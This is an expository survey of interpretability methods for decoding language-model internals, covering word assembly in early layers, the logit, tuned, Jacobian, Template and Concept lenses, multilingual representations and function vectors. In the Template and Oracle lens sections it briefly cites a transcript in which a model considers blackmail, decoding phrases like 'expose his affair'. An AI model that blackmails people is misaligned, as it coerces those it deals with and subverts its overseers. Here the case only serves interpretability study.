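The usual vocabulary projection might miss it too. Kaplan and colleagues compared vectors with the input embeddings because they were looking for the current word rather than a prediction of the next one. Unlike GPT-2, Llama 2 has separate matrices for embedding input tokens and predicting the next token. An MLP output in Llama 2 could therefore closely match the input embedding of "France" even if no form of the word appears in its top-token list.

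### How early layers put words together

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this assembly to particular components. They also split single-token words in two. They measured how well the model reassembled each word by the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the vector at the second piece and the vector the model computes for the intact word. They then paired words the model reassembles well with words it reassembles badly, and copied one component's output from the good run into the bad one.

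Some pairs of words, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", share their second piece. The last piece is then the same in both runs, so any difference at that position must arrive through attention. In Llama 2 7B, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap to the other word. Other pairs, such as "folder" and "food", share their first piece, "fo". For these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, and copying the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. So attention brings information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

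The attention signal points only slightly towards the whole word. The three most important heads write vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.053 to the word's embedding. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically differs from zero by about 0.016.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP doesn't retrieve words from a key-value memory. When they scaled the output of layer 1's MLP from zero to its normal size, similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because scaling the output of a lookup table would also move the residual stream gradually. The lookup happens before the scaling, so varying the MLP's input would be a better test.

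They found the same division of labour in twelve models, though its depth varied. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, needed one to five layers to close most of the gap, while models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten. When Geva and colleagues zeroed early MLP outputs in GPT-2, the attributes rate may therefore have dropped partly because the model could no longer assemble the subject's name and so couldn't look up anything about the subject.

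All of this evidence comes from words that also exist as single tokens, because the method compares a split word with its single-token version. It can't be applied to names such as Beats Music, which have no single-token version. A model may assemble these names in the same way, but it has probably had less training on a rare name than on "folder".

### Adding rows for longer concepts

If the vocabulary has no row for a concept, researchers can try to construct it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes two ways to do this, both extensions of the Jacobian lens.

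Their Template Lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that end just before w would naturally appear. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the residual stream at the last position, which gives a vector μ_w for each layer. The word's new direction is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the stream over all passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common, and the inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever the next word is. The dot product of t_w with an internal vector then serves as a score for the whole word.

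In one transcript where the model is considering blackmail, the Jacobian lens shows only "black", while the Template Lens shows "blackmail". On 126 questions that require an unstated intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens became much less accurate as the concept's name grew from one token to four, while the Template Lens's accuracy stayed about the same. The Template Lens's directions also affect the model's answers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German".

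The method learns which contexts come before a word, so in early layers it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept. A few words also rank highly in many texts where they are irrelevant. In the last layer, where the word the model was about to write should be easiest to read, that word was in the top ten only 67% of the time.

The Oracle Lens doesn't need a fixed list. The researchers first train a model to turn any phrase into a template direction. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose directions add up to the vector under study. For the blackmail transcript, its phrases include "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained on average only 31% of the variance in the vectors after rescaling.

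Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose Concept Lens, a method that needs less computation. It takes high-ranking tokens, such as "black", from an existing lens and has the model complete each one using the prompt as context, which might give "black hole" and "black coffee". It then places each candidate in a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". To represent the candidate, it averages the model's vectors over parts of this sentence and subtracts what is normally there. It ranks the candidates by how well they match the vector under study.

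Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 prompts in each of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt might describe the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to infer "black hole" before answering "event horizon". The table shows how often the intermediate concept reached the top ten in at least one layer within a band of middle layers, averaged over the models. R-lens is a variant of the Jacobian lens that works better in early layers.

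| Method | Concept in the top ten | Same, with the concept added to the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Template Lens | 21.7% | 74% |
| Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens | 36.6% | 89% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 54.5% | 90% |

Most of the Template Lens's failures come from gaps in its word list, which contained only 25.7% of the concepts even after Gong and colleagues enlarged it to 38,400 entries. The lens's directions work fairly well for the words on the list.

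The lenses take very different amounts of computing to prepare. Preparing Concept Lens for a 27-billion-parameter model took 0.1 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, with a lens already in place. Gong and colleagues put the Template Lens at 20 to 30 A100-hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for generating text, and estimate that the Oracle Lens takes 2,000 to 4,000 A100-hours for a single layer.

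Unlike the other two, Concept Lens has the weakness of using the prompt to propose candidates. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases. But a person given a prompt about gravity trapping light and the word "black" would also guess "black hole", without any access to the model's internal vectors. To address this, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the internal vector with one from another prompt, which shifted the ranking towards that prompt's concept. They also swapped one concept's direction for another's. This brought the answer that fits the new concept into the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions of the same size.

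These tests used the residual stream. The same directions could score an MLP output or a value vector for "San Francisco" as a whole, which would distinguish it from "San Diego". It is unclear whether they would work as well there, because a single update contains much less of the context that the researchers used to build the directions.

### Middle layers that decode to English

A projection can also show the right concept in an unexpected language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 with text such as a list of French words and their Chinese translations, with the translation of the last word, "fleur", left blank. They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, and used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the Chinese answer, 花, and its English equivalent, "flower".

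In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, then fell as the Chinese word's grew, and the Chinese word became the more probable one in the last few layers. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. About 90% of Llama 2's training data is English and only 0.13% is Chinese.

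Requiring single tokens left only 139 Chinese words. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied longer, open-ended text by having four models write 720 sentences each and checking whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens before the model wrote it. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, whose training covered the most languages. English equivalents usually appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Some matches in European languages are ambiguous because the word is spelled the same in English, like Dutch "water".

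However, the middle layers don't always decode mainly to English. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared three models translating from English to Chinese. Llama 3.1 8B decoded mainly to English until the last layers, while a version of Llama 2 with extra Chinese training decoded mainly to Chinese. The smaller Aya 23 model activated several languages in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, although English was still the strongest. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that on an English science question, CAT-Thinking showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers on, while Qwen3 and Swallow showed many Chinese tokens.

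### One concept under many labels

When a vector represents a concept in several languages, the concept's score can be split among the tokens for it. Suppose a projection gives "water" a probability of 6%, "Water" 5%, "eau" 4%, "agua" 4%, "Wasser" 4% and "水" 5%, while "ice" has 9%. The six tokens for water total 28%, about three times as much as "ice", but "ice" is the top token.

Trinley and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all known translations and synonyms in 13 languages, but their method works only if the concept is known in advance. Someone reading a value vector's list has to recognise that "eau" and "水" both mean "water", and annotators who know only English would probably underestimate how coherent the list is.

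Different scripts split the score further, because a single word can appear in two spellings. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found pieces of words in Latin letters in a model's last ten layers, even when the language normally uses another script. Fragments are also hard to assign to a language. For example, "an" is a word in English and French and a common piece of words in many other languages. *LinguaMap* (2026) therefore joins the decoded fragments into whole words before identifying their language.

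The extraction rate has a similar problem with prompts in other languages. In the Chinese translation task, an MLP update with "flower" at the top wouldn't count, because the model outputs 花. But the update may still have supplied the concept, leaving only the choice of language to later layers. A low extraction rate in Chinese could therefore mean that the model recalls facts differently in Chinese, or that it recalls them the same way and the measure fails to detect it.

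### Neurons that serve several languages

If models share concepts between languages, they may also share the neurons that store facts. Researchers who follow the knowledge neuron approach look for language-independent knowledge neurons by searching on the same fact in several languages and keeping the neurons that score highly in all of them. The doubts about that search apply here too, since a neuron that helps with "The capital of France is" in both English and Chinese may just promote cities or signal that the answer should be a name. Comparing the neurons found for different facts with the same relation would help rule this out.

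The evidence for sharing between languages is better at the level of whole layers. Schut and colleagues used the noise-and-restore method on questions about capitals and found that similar layers mattered whichever language they asked in. When they mixed the vectors for the same fact in two languages, accuracy stayed roughly between the accuracies for the two languages. We would expect this if the vectors share a part for the fact and differ in a part for the language.

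A neuron shared between languages would have the same value vector in each, so with a positive coefficient it couldn't favour "flower" in English text and 花 in Chinese text. Something else in the model would have to select the language, and the neuron's token list would show only whichever tokens were closest to the shared concept.

### English thought or the nearest label

Researchers disagree about why English tokens appear. The model might translate the prompt into English, work out the answer and translate it back. Or it might use concepts that belong to no language, and the projection might show them as English words because English tokens are the closest ones in the vocabulary.

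Wendler and colleagues favour the second view, but add that the concept space lies closer to English than to other languages. Even a small difference in distance can make a list look almost entirely English. Suppose a vector of length 40 represents the concept of a flower, and all unembedding rows have length 1. If the vector's cosine similarity is 0.5 with the row for "flower" and 0.4 with the row for 花, their logits are 20 and 16. This makes "flower" about 55 times as likely as 花, although the vector is nearly as close to the row for 花.

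Schut and colleagues defend a more English-centred view with an experiment on steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a topic. When they steered sentences in other languages towards topics such as animals, vectors made from English text generally worked better than vectors made from text in the sentence's own language. They argue that in a universal space, vectors from any language should work about equally well. But the English vectors could also be better estimates of a language-neutral concept, because the model has seen much more English and represents it more precisely.

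Gurnee and colleagues show that the directions labelled in English affect the answer, so the English tokens in the list aren't just a side effect of reading the vector. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing these directions with the ones for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". The result still fits both views, since swapping a language-neutral concept whose nearest label is "big" would have the same effect. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) copied internal vectors between prompts and concluded that Llama models represent concepts independently of language.

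Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separate the language signal from the content. They took texts that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good run's target was English, copying at layer 16 made the model switch to English in most cases. A vector from a different text worked just as well, so the vector at this layer pushed the model towards English but carried no detectable content.

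Content began to transfer one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying the vector from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying a vector from another question gave 26%, about the same as guessing. Non-English target languages were determined only around layer 24. The order was the same in two other models.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default to English. But in the layer 16 comparison, the good run's prompt had asked for English, so the result could also mean that the model acts on a request for English earlier than on a request for another language. Under either interpretation, the English signal at that layer isn't a translation of the content. A list of English words in the middle layers could therefore combine a general push towards English with a concept that isn't specific to English.

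English words with two meanings might help settle the dispute. French uses "rive" for the bank of a river and "banque" for a financial one. If a model turns "rive" into the English word "bank", it should become slightly more likely to use French words about money later in the text. If "bank" is only a label for a neutral concept of a riverside, French words about money should not become more likely.

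## What other read-outs recover from the same representations

A token list can be meaningless because the vector contains nothing relevant, or because the unembedding matrix is the wrong tool for reading it. A layer's output reaches that matrix directly through the residual stream, but later layers also take it as input and could transform an unreadable direction into one the matrix can decode.

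In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) projected each MLP output onto the vocabulary and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores, using models of the same size and basic design as the smallest GPT-2. The angle stayed near 85° (a cosine similarity of about 0.09) until the last four layers, then fell to about 55° (0.57) at the output. So in most layers, the list of tokens from an MLP output is a poor guide to the next word the model predicts.

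Oskin argues that this separation is useful because attention averages vectors from several positions and would blur any predictions they contained. To test this, Oskin rotated these vectors by 10° towards the unembedding directions. This raised the model's loss 64 times as much as rotating them by the same angle in a random direction. When each position kept its own rotated vector, with no averaging, the two rotations did about equal damage. So keeping information where the unembedding matrix can't read it seems to be useful.

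But the early layers may not already contain the answer in another form. In Oskin's models, the final prediction became the top token and stayed there from layer 9 of 12 on average, and at 39% of positions this happened only in the last layer. The best-fitting rotation of the earlier stream explained only 38% of the change over these late layers, and much of the later stream was new content. A decoder that produces "Apple" from layer 4 may therefore be predicting what later layers will add.

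### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It puts a trained map between the residual stream h and the unembedding matrix U:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U norm(A h + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, and norm is the model's final layer normalisation. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which repeats the procedure, starts with A as the identity and b as zero, which is the logit lens, then adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Training needs only ordinary text, since the model's own predictions are the targets. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the method was originally motivated by the fact that the distributions of internal vectors differ more between layers that are further apart, and that the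 logit lens favours certain tokens.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the tuned lens with two other lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens predicted the final output best at every depth. But in the first third of the network, its matrix A was close to the identity, and nearly all of the improvement came from its bias vector b. Because b is the same for every input, it can improve predictions on average but adds no information about the text.

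The constant also drops out when one reads a single neuron. If a sub-update mv joins the stream, the input to the final normalisation changes by

A(h + mv) + b − (A h + b) = m A v

Because A is close to the identity in these early layers, the tuned lens would give a value vector nearly the same top-token list as the logit lens does, even if it predicts the next word much better from the whole stream.

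The tuned lens has a different problem in later layers, where it tends to show the model's final output instead of intermediate steps. One question requires identifying Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onward, while "Mars" appeared only in some layers and ranked lower.

A trained map can rely on signals the model doesn't use, because training rewards any signal that predicts the output. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream, p and q, are always equal in ordinary text, and later layers use only p to predict "Apple". The map can weight them 1 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.5, and predict equally well. With the second pair of weights, a value vector that writes only to q seems to promote "Apple" but has no effect on the model's answer.

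### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the trained map with a measured one. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of the final stream when one slightly changes each number of the stream at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many texts and positions:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t and all t′ from t onwards

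J-lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J h))

Each layer has one matrix J, and setting J to the identity gives the logit lens. The researchers used 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens, but ten were enough to beat the other two lenses. In the example above, the Jacobian gives p a weight of 1 and q a weight of 0, because changing q has no effect. The average also includes later positions, so the J-lens can in principle detect that a vector at "Music" affects the prediction at "by".

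Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts that require a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires "spider". They measured how highly each lens ranked the concept in its best layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and larger on arithmetic, translation, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worst, and found almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

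The table shows roughly what the three lenses gave at each depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Guesses that hardly depend on the input | Noise |
| 38–58% | Mostly noise | Final output | Intermediate concepts start to appear |
| 62–92% | Intermediate concepts | Final output | Intermediate concepts |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

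The second row shows the clearest case of a wrong decoder, since the J-lens often recovers concepts that plain projection (the logit lens) misses. The two methods agree more closely in deeper layers, and Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction for the same concept.

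These results may not carry over to small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In the remaining layer it was only slightly better, with an average rank of 220 versus 221, and more data and tuning didn't help. The choice of test matters here too, since even in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which may make the logit lens unusually hard to beat.

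The J-lens itself may cause the noise in early layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that errors build up as derivatives are calculated back through more layers. The R-lens calculates these derivatives with a different rule, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that the R-lens produces fewer irrelevant tokens and reveals some intermediate concepts earlier.

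Averaging could also hide facts that matter only occasionally. Suppose a direction at "Music" encodes ownership by Apple and raises the logit of "Apple" by 1, but only at the one position in 1,000 where an owner's name should come next. Its average effect on "Apple" is 0.001, so "Apple" tops the list only if the direction's average effect on every other token is even smaller. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each, which should reduce this problem.

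### A test with countries

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether J-lens directions support factual recall. In prompts about a country's capital, language, continent and one other attribute, they replaced the country's J-lens direction with another country's in a band of middle layers. If the directions support recall, replacing France's with China's should make the model answer as if the prompt were about China.

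The new country's attribute became the top answer in 42 of 48 trials. The same replacement worked for different attributes, so the direction seems to identify the country, and later layers seem to compute the requested attribute. Finding "France" in the list identifies the subject but doesn't explain how the model gets to "Paris".

The method worked less well for other subjects, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers. It never worked for numbers. Success was more likely when the original concept's J-lens direction was strong in the stream, so concepts that the lens barely detects are harder to change with it.

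In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was already likely to write next. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. They conclude that one-step factual recall can work without these directions. However, scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The multiple-choice test may be easier because the right answer is in the prompt. Keeping the directions for likely next tokens also protects the answer, so the experiment can't show whether recall depends on a readable answer.

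### Decoders made for one relation

The lenses so far give one list per vector, whatever the question is. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez and colleagues made a separate decoder for each relation. For a relation r, such as "plays the instrument", they approximate the model's computation from the subject's vector s to the attribute's vector o as

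o ≈ W_r s + b_r

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" approximates how a model recalls a fact with a separate linear map for each relation, such as the instrument a person plays. The map takes s, the model's hidden vector for the subject, to o, the vector from which the model predicts the answer. Its matrix, W_r, is the Jacobian of o with respect to s, averaged over a handful of known examples. Projecting o onto the vocabulary gives a list of tokens that answers a particular question about the subject. For example, the instrument map applied to the vector for Miles Davis gives "trumpet".

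This solves the dilution problem, because all the prompts used to make the map are about the same relation. It also covers every path from the subject to the answer, whereas multiplying by one head's W_OV covers only the path through that head. In principle, W_r v would give a single neuron's contribution to answers about ownership. The approximation works well for only some relations. For others, the model answers correctly, but no single linear map from the subject's vector reproduces its answer.

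Patchscopes inserts the vector into the model's run on another prompt, so it needs no new map. Avrahamy and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues used prompts that repeat words, but a prompt ending in "is owned by" could elicit an attribute instead. The remaining layers decode the vector, so the result can depend on it in non-linear ways and can be several tokens long.

The table compares what the methods need and how they apply to a value vector v. It leaves out layer normalisation.

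| Method | Needs | Reading of a value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing beyond the model | U v, the direct effect |
| Tuned lens | Ordinary text and training | U A v, without the constant b |
| J-lens | Ordinary text and derivatives | U J v, the average effect through later layers |
| Linear relation decoding | A few known facts per relation | U W_r v, the effect on answers about one relation |
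| Patchscopes | A suitable prompt | Text generated after inserting v |

All five can also read an MLP output, but most of the tests above used the residual stream, and their results may not hold for its individual components.

### Could the decoder supply the answer?

A better decoder may recover more facts from a vector because it supplies some of them itself. Suppose the vector at "Music" identifies Beats Music but contains nothing about its owner. Inserting that vector into a prompt that ends in "is owned by" could still produce "Apple", because the model's layers would look up the owner while processing the new prompt. The result would show that the model stores the fact, but not that the vector contains it.

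Patchscopes can also produce output that doesn't reflect what the vector contains. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override the inserted information. For example, if a text says that Apple has just sold Beats Music, the method might still produce "Apple".

Even a linear map can act as a lookup table. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can map any 200 linearly independent vectors to any 200 others. If a model had 200 such vectors that encoded only which country each one represented, some matrix would still map each country's vector to its capital's.

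Testing on held-out subjects is the usual way to guard against memorisation. A map trained on pairs from ten countries can't have memorised the capitals of the other 190, so if it gets those right, the vectors must share some structure that relates countries to capitals. This argument is weaker for Jacobian methods because they take their map from the model's later layers, which may store the link between France and Paris. If they do, the map correctly describes how the model uses the vector, but part of the fact is stored in the map rather than the vector.

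A different check is to give the decoder random vectors. If it still often answers "Apple", it is probably guessing from the prompt or favouring common answers. This control can't detect a decoder that correctly identifies the company and then looks up its owner, because a random vector doesn't identify any company. To test for that, one could use the vector at "Music" from before the early MLPs have added attributes. If the decoder finds "Apple" equally often in that vector, its success is not evidence of what those MLPs wrote.

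The text used to make a lens can also influence the result. *Sparse Readout Prism* found that a lens made from English text and one made from Chinese text produce tokens in different languages from the same internal vector. As a control that uses no text, it proposes splitting the unembedding matrix into features that each affect a group of tokens. The same feature was dominant under both lenses for 77 of 80 prompts. So the lenses seem to recover the same main content but produce words for it in different languages.

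Interventions come closest to an answer because they test the vector's effect on the model. For each of 90 two-step factual questions, Gurnee and colleagues constructed a direction for the unstated concept without using the J-lens. They then split the direction into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The reproducible part made up only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's direction changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the reproducible part in later layers.

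Another experiment tested whether the direction for a concept like "spider" already contains the answer, "8". If it did, swapping the concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the concept worked earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which is good evidence that the lens had found a real intermediate step.

### Vectors that change answers without naming them

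*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) presents the strongest case against reading vectors as words. It studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf computes each one as the average residual stream on prompts with examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without them. Adding the vector to the residual stream on a new prompt can make the model give, for instance, a word's antonym or past tense.

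Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, measuring how often the model answered correctly after adding the vector and how often the logit lens, without the vector, had the right token in its top ten in the best layer. Both measures reached a 10% threshold in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only the vector in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one.

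For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, adding the function vector at layer 4 gave up to 88% accuracy (66.5% on average across prompt wordings), while the logit lens found at most 5.6% of the capitals. This gap is probably less dramatic than it looks, because the lens's best result came from the last layer, where it gives the model's own next-token scores. Without the function vector, then, the model itself rarely had the expected token among its ten most likely next tokens, so there may have been no answer to read.

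The function vector was also tested more leniently than the lens. It succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five, but the lens had to show one particular token. If the model writes another word before "Paris", the answer is correct only by the function vector's test. This may be why the lens recovered at most 7.8% of the capitals even after Nadaf had added the vector.

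The function vectors' own token lists are better evidence. Even for vectors that gave over 90% accuracy, the top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", and on average only 0.3% to 3.5% of them were correct answers to any question in the task. But the same vector has to work for every country or verb, so it can't contain one particular answer. Nadaf reasonably interprets these vectors as instructions for a computation. In Llama, however, the list for the vector that gives a word's first letter is mostly single characters, much as some attention heads promote a whole class of answers.

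Nadaf used a simplified tuned lens to check whether a better decoder would help. For this check, Nadaf counts 14 cases where only the vector succeeds, instead of ten, and 13 of them remained. The exception improved from 4.7% to 12.8%. However, this lens can only rescale each number in the stream and add a constant. Unlike the original tuned lens, it can't move information from one direction to another, so the check doesn't rule out a rotated representation.

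Nadaf then trained small neural networks to find the answers in the stream and tested them on held-out inputs. As a control, identical networks learned randomly shuffled answers. The trained networks found answers in five of the ten original cases. The clearest case was the first-letter task in Gemma 2 9B, where the logit lens found 8.1% of the answers and the network found 91.2%, compared with 34.6% for the control. The stream therefore contained information that the logit lens mostly missed because it decodes with the unembedding matrix.

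The other five cases are less clear than Nadaf suggests in calling them invisible to every decoder. Three involve the colours of objects, where a network that only learns which colours are common gets the right one into its top ten about 88% of the time, leaving very little room to detect real information. Another involves synonyms, and a network can hardly learn to output a word that never appeared as an answer in training. These failures don't show that the information is missing. Nadaf also didn't try the J-lens, which would be a fairer test of a vector that takes effect through 28 later layers.

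### Failures that a better decoder can fix

The first-letter result and the J-lens's success in the middle of Claude Sonnet 4.5 both show failures of alignment, where the stream contained the information and a map other than the unembedding matrix made it readable. The attributes that attention extracts from the subject's vector are probably another example, since each head applies its own map before the answer reaches the unembedding matrix.

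A new linear map J doesn't separate the concepts mixed in a vector. Applying J to 0.98a + 0.2b gives 0.98Ja + 0.2Jb, so a strong concept can still hide a weak one, and splitting them would require a method such as ROTATE. A new map also can't recover a fact from one neuron when the fact is spread over thousands. In the encoder-decoder memory by Dugan and colleagues, the value vectors are the same whatever facts the MLP stores, so no decoder could find a fact in them.

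Some vectors have a function that no word describes. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the features of a sparse autoencoder. After they excluded features that mainly trigger the next word, at most about 15% of the features in any layer strongly favoured a few tokens. The rest included features for section headings and for the first digit of a page range, and the top tokens for these features were unrelated to their function.

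Single neurons may gain less from the J-lens than the residual stream does. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each MLP layer responds to different directions from the layer before. The layers responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones, but they responded no more strongly to individual neurons' value vectors than to random directions. If most value vectors were close to a J-lens direction, the layers should have responded similarly strongly to them.
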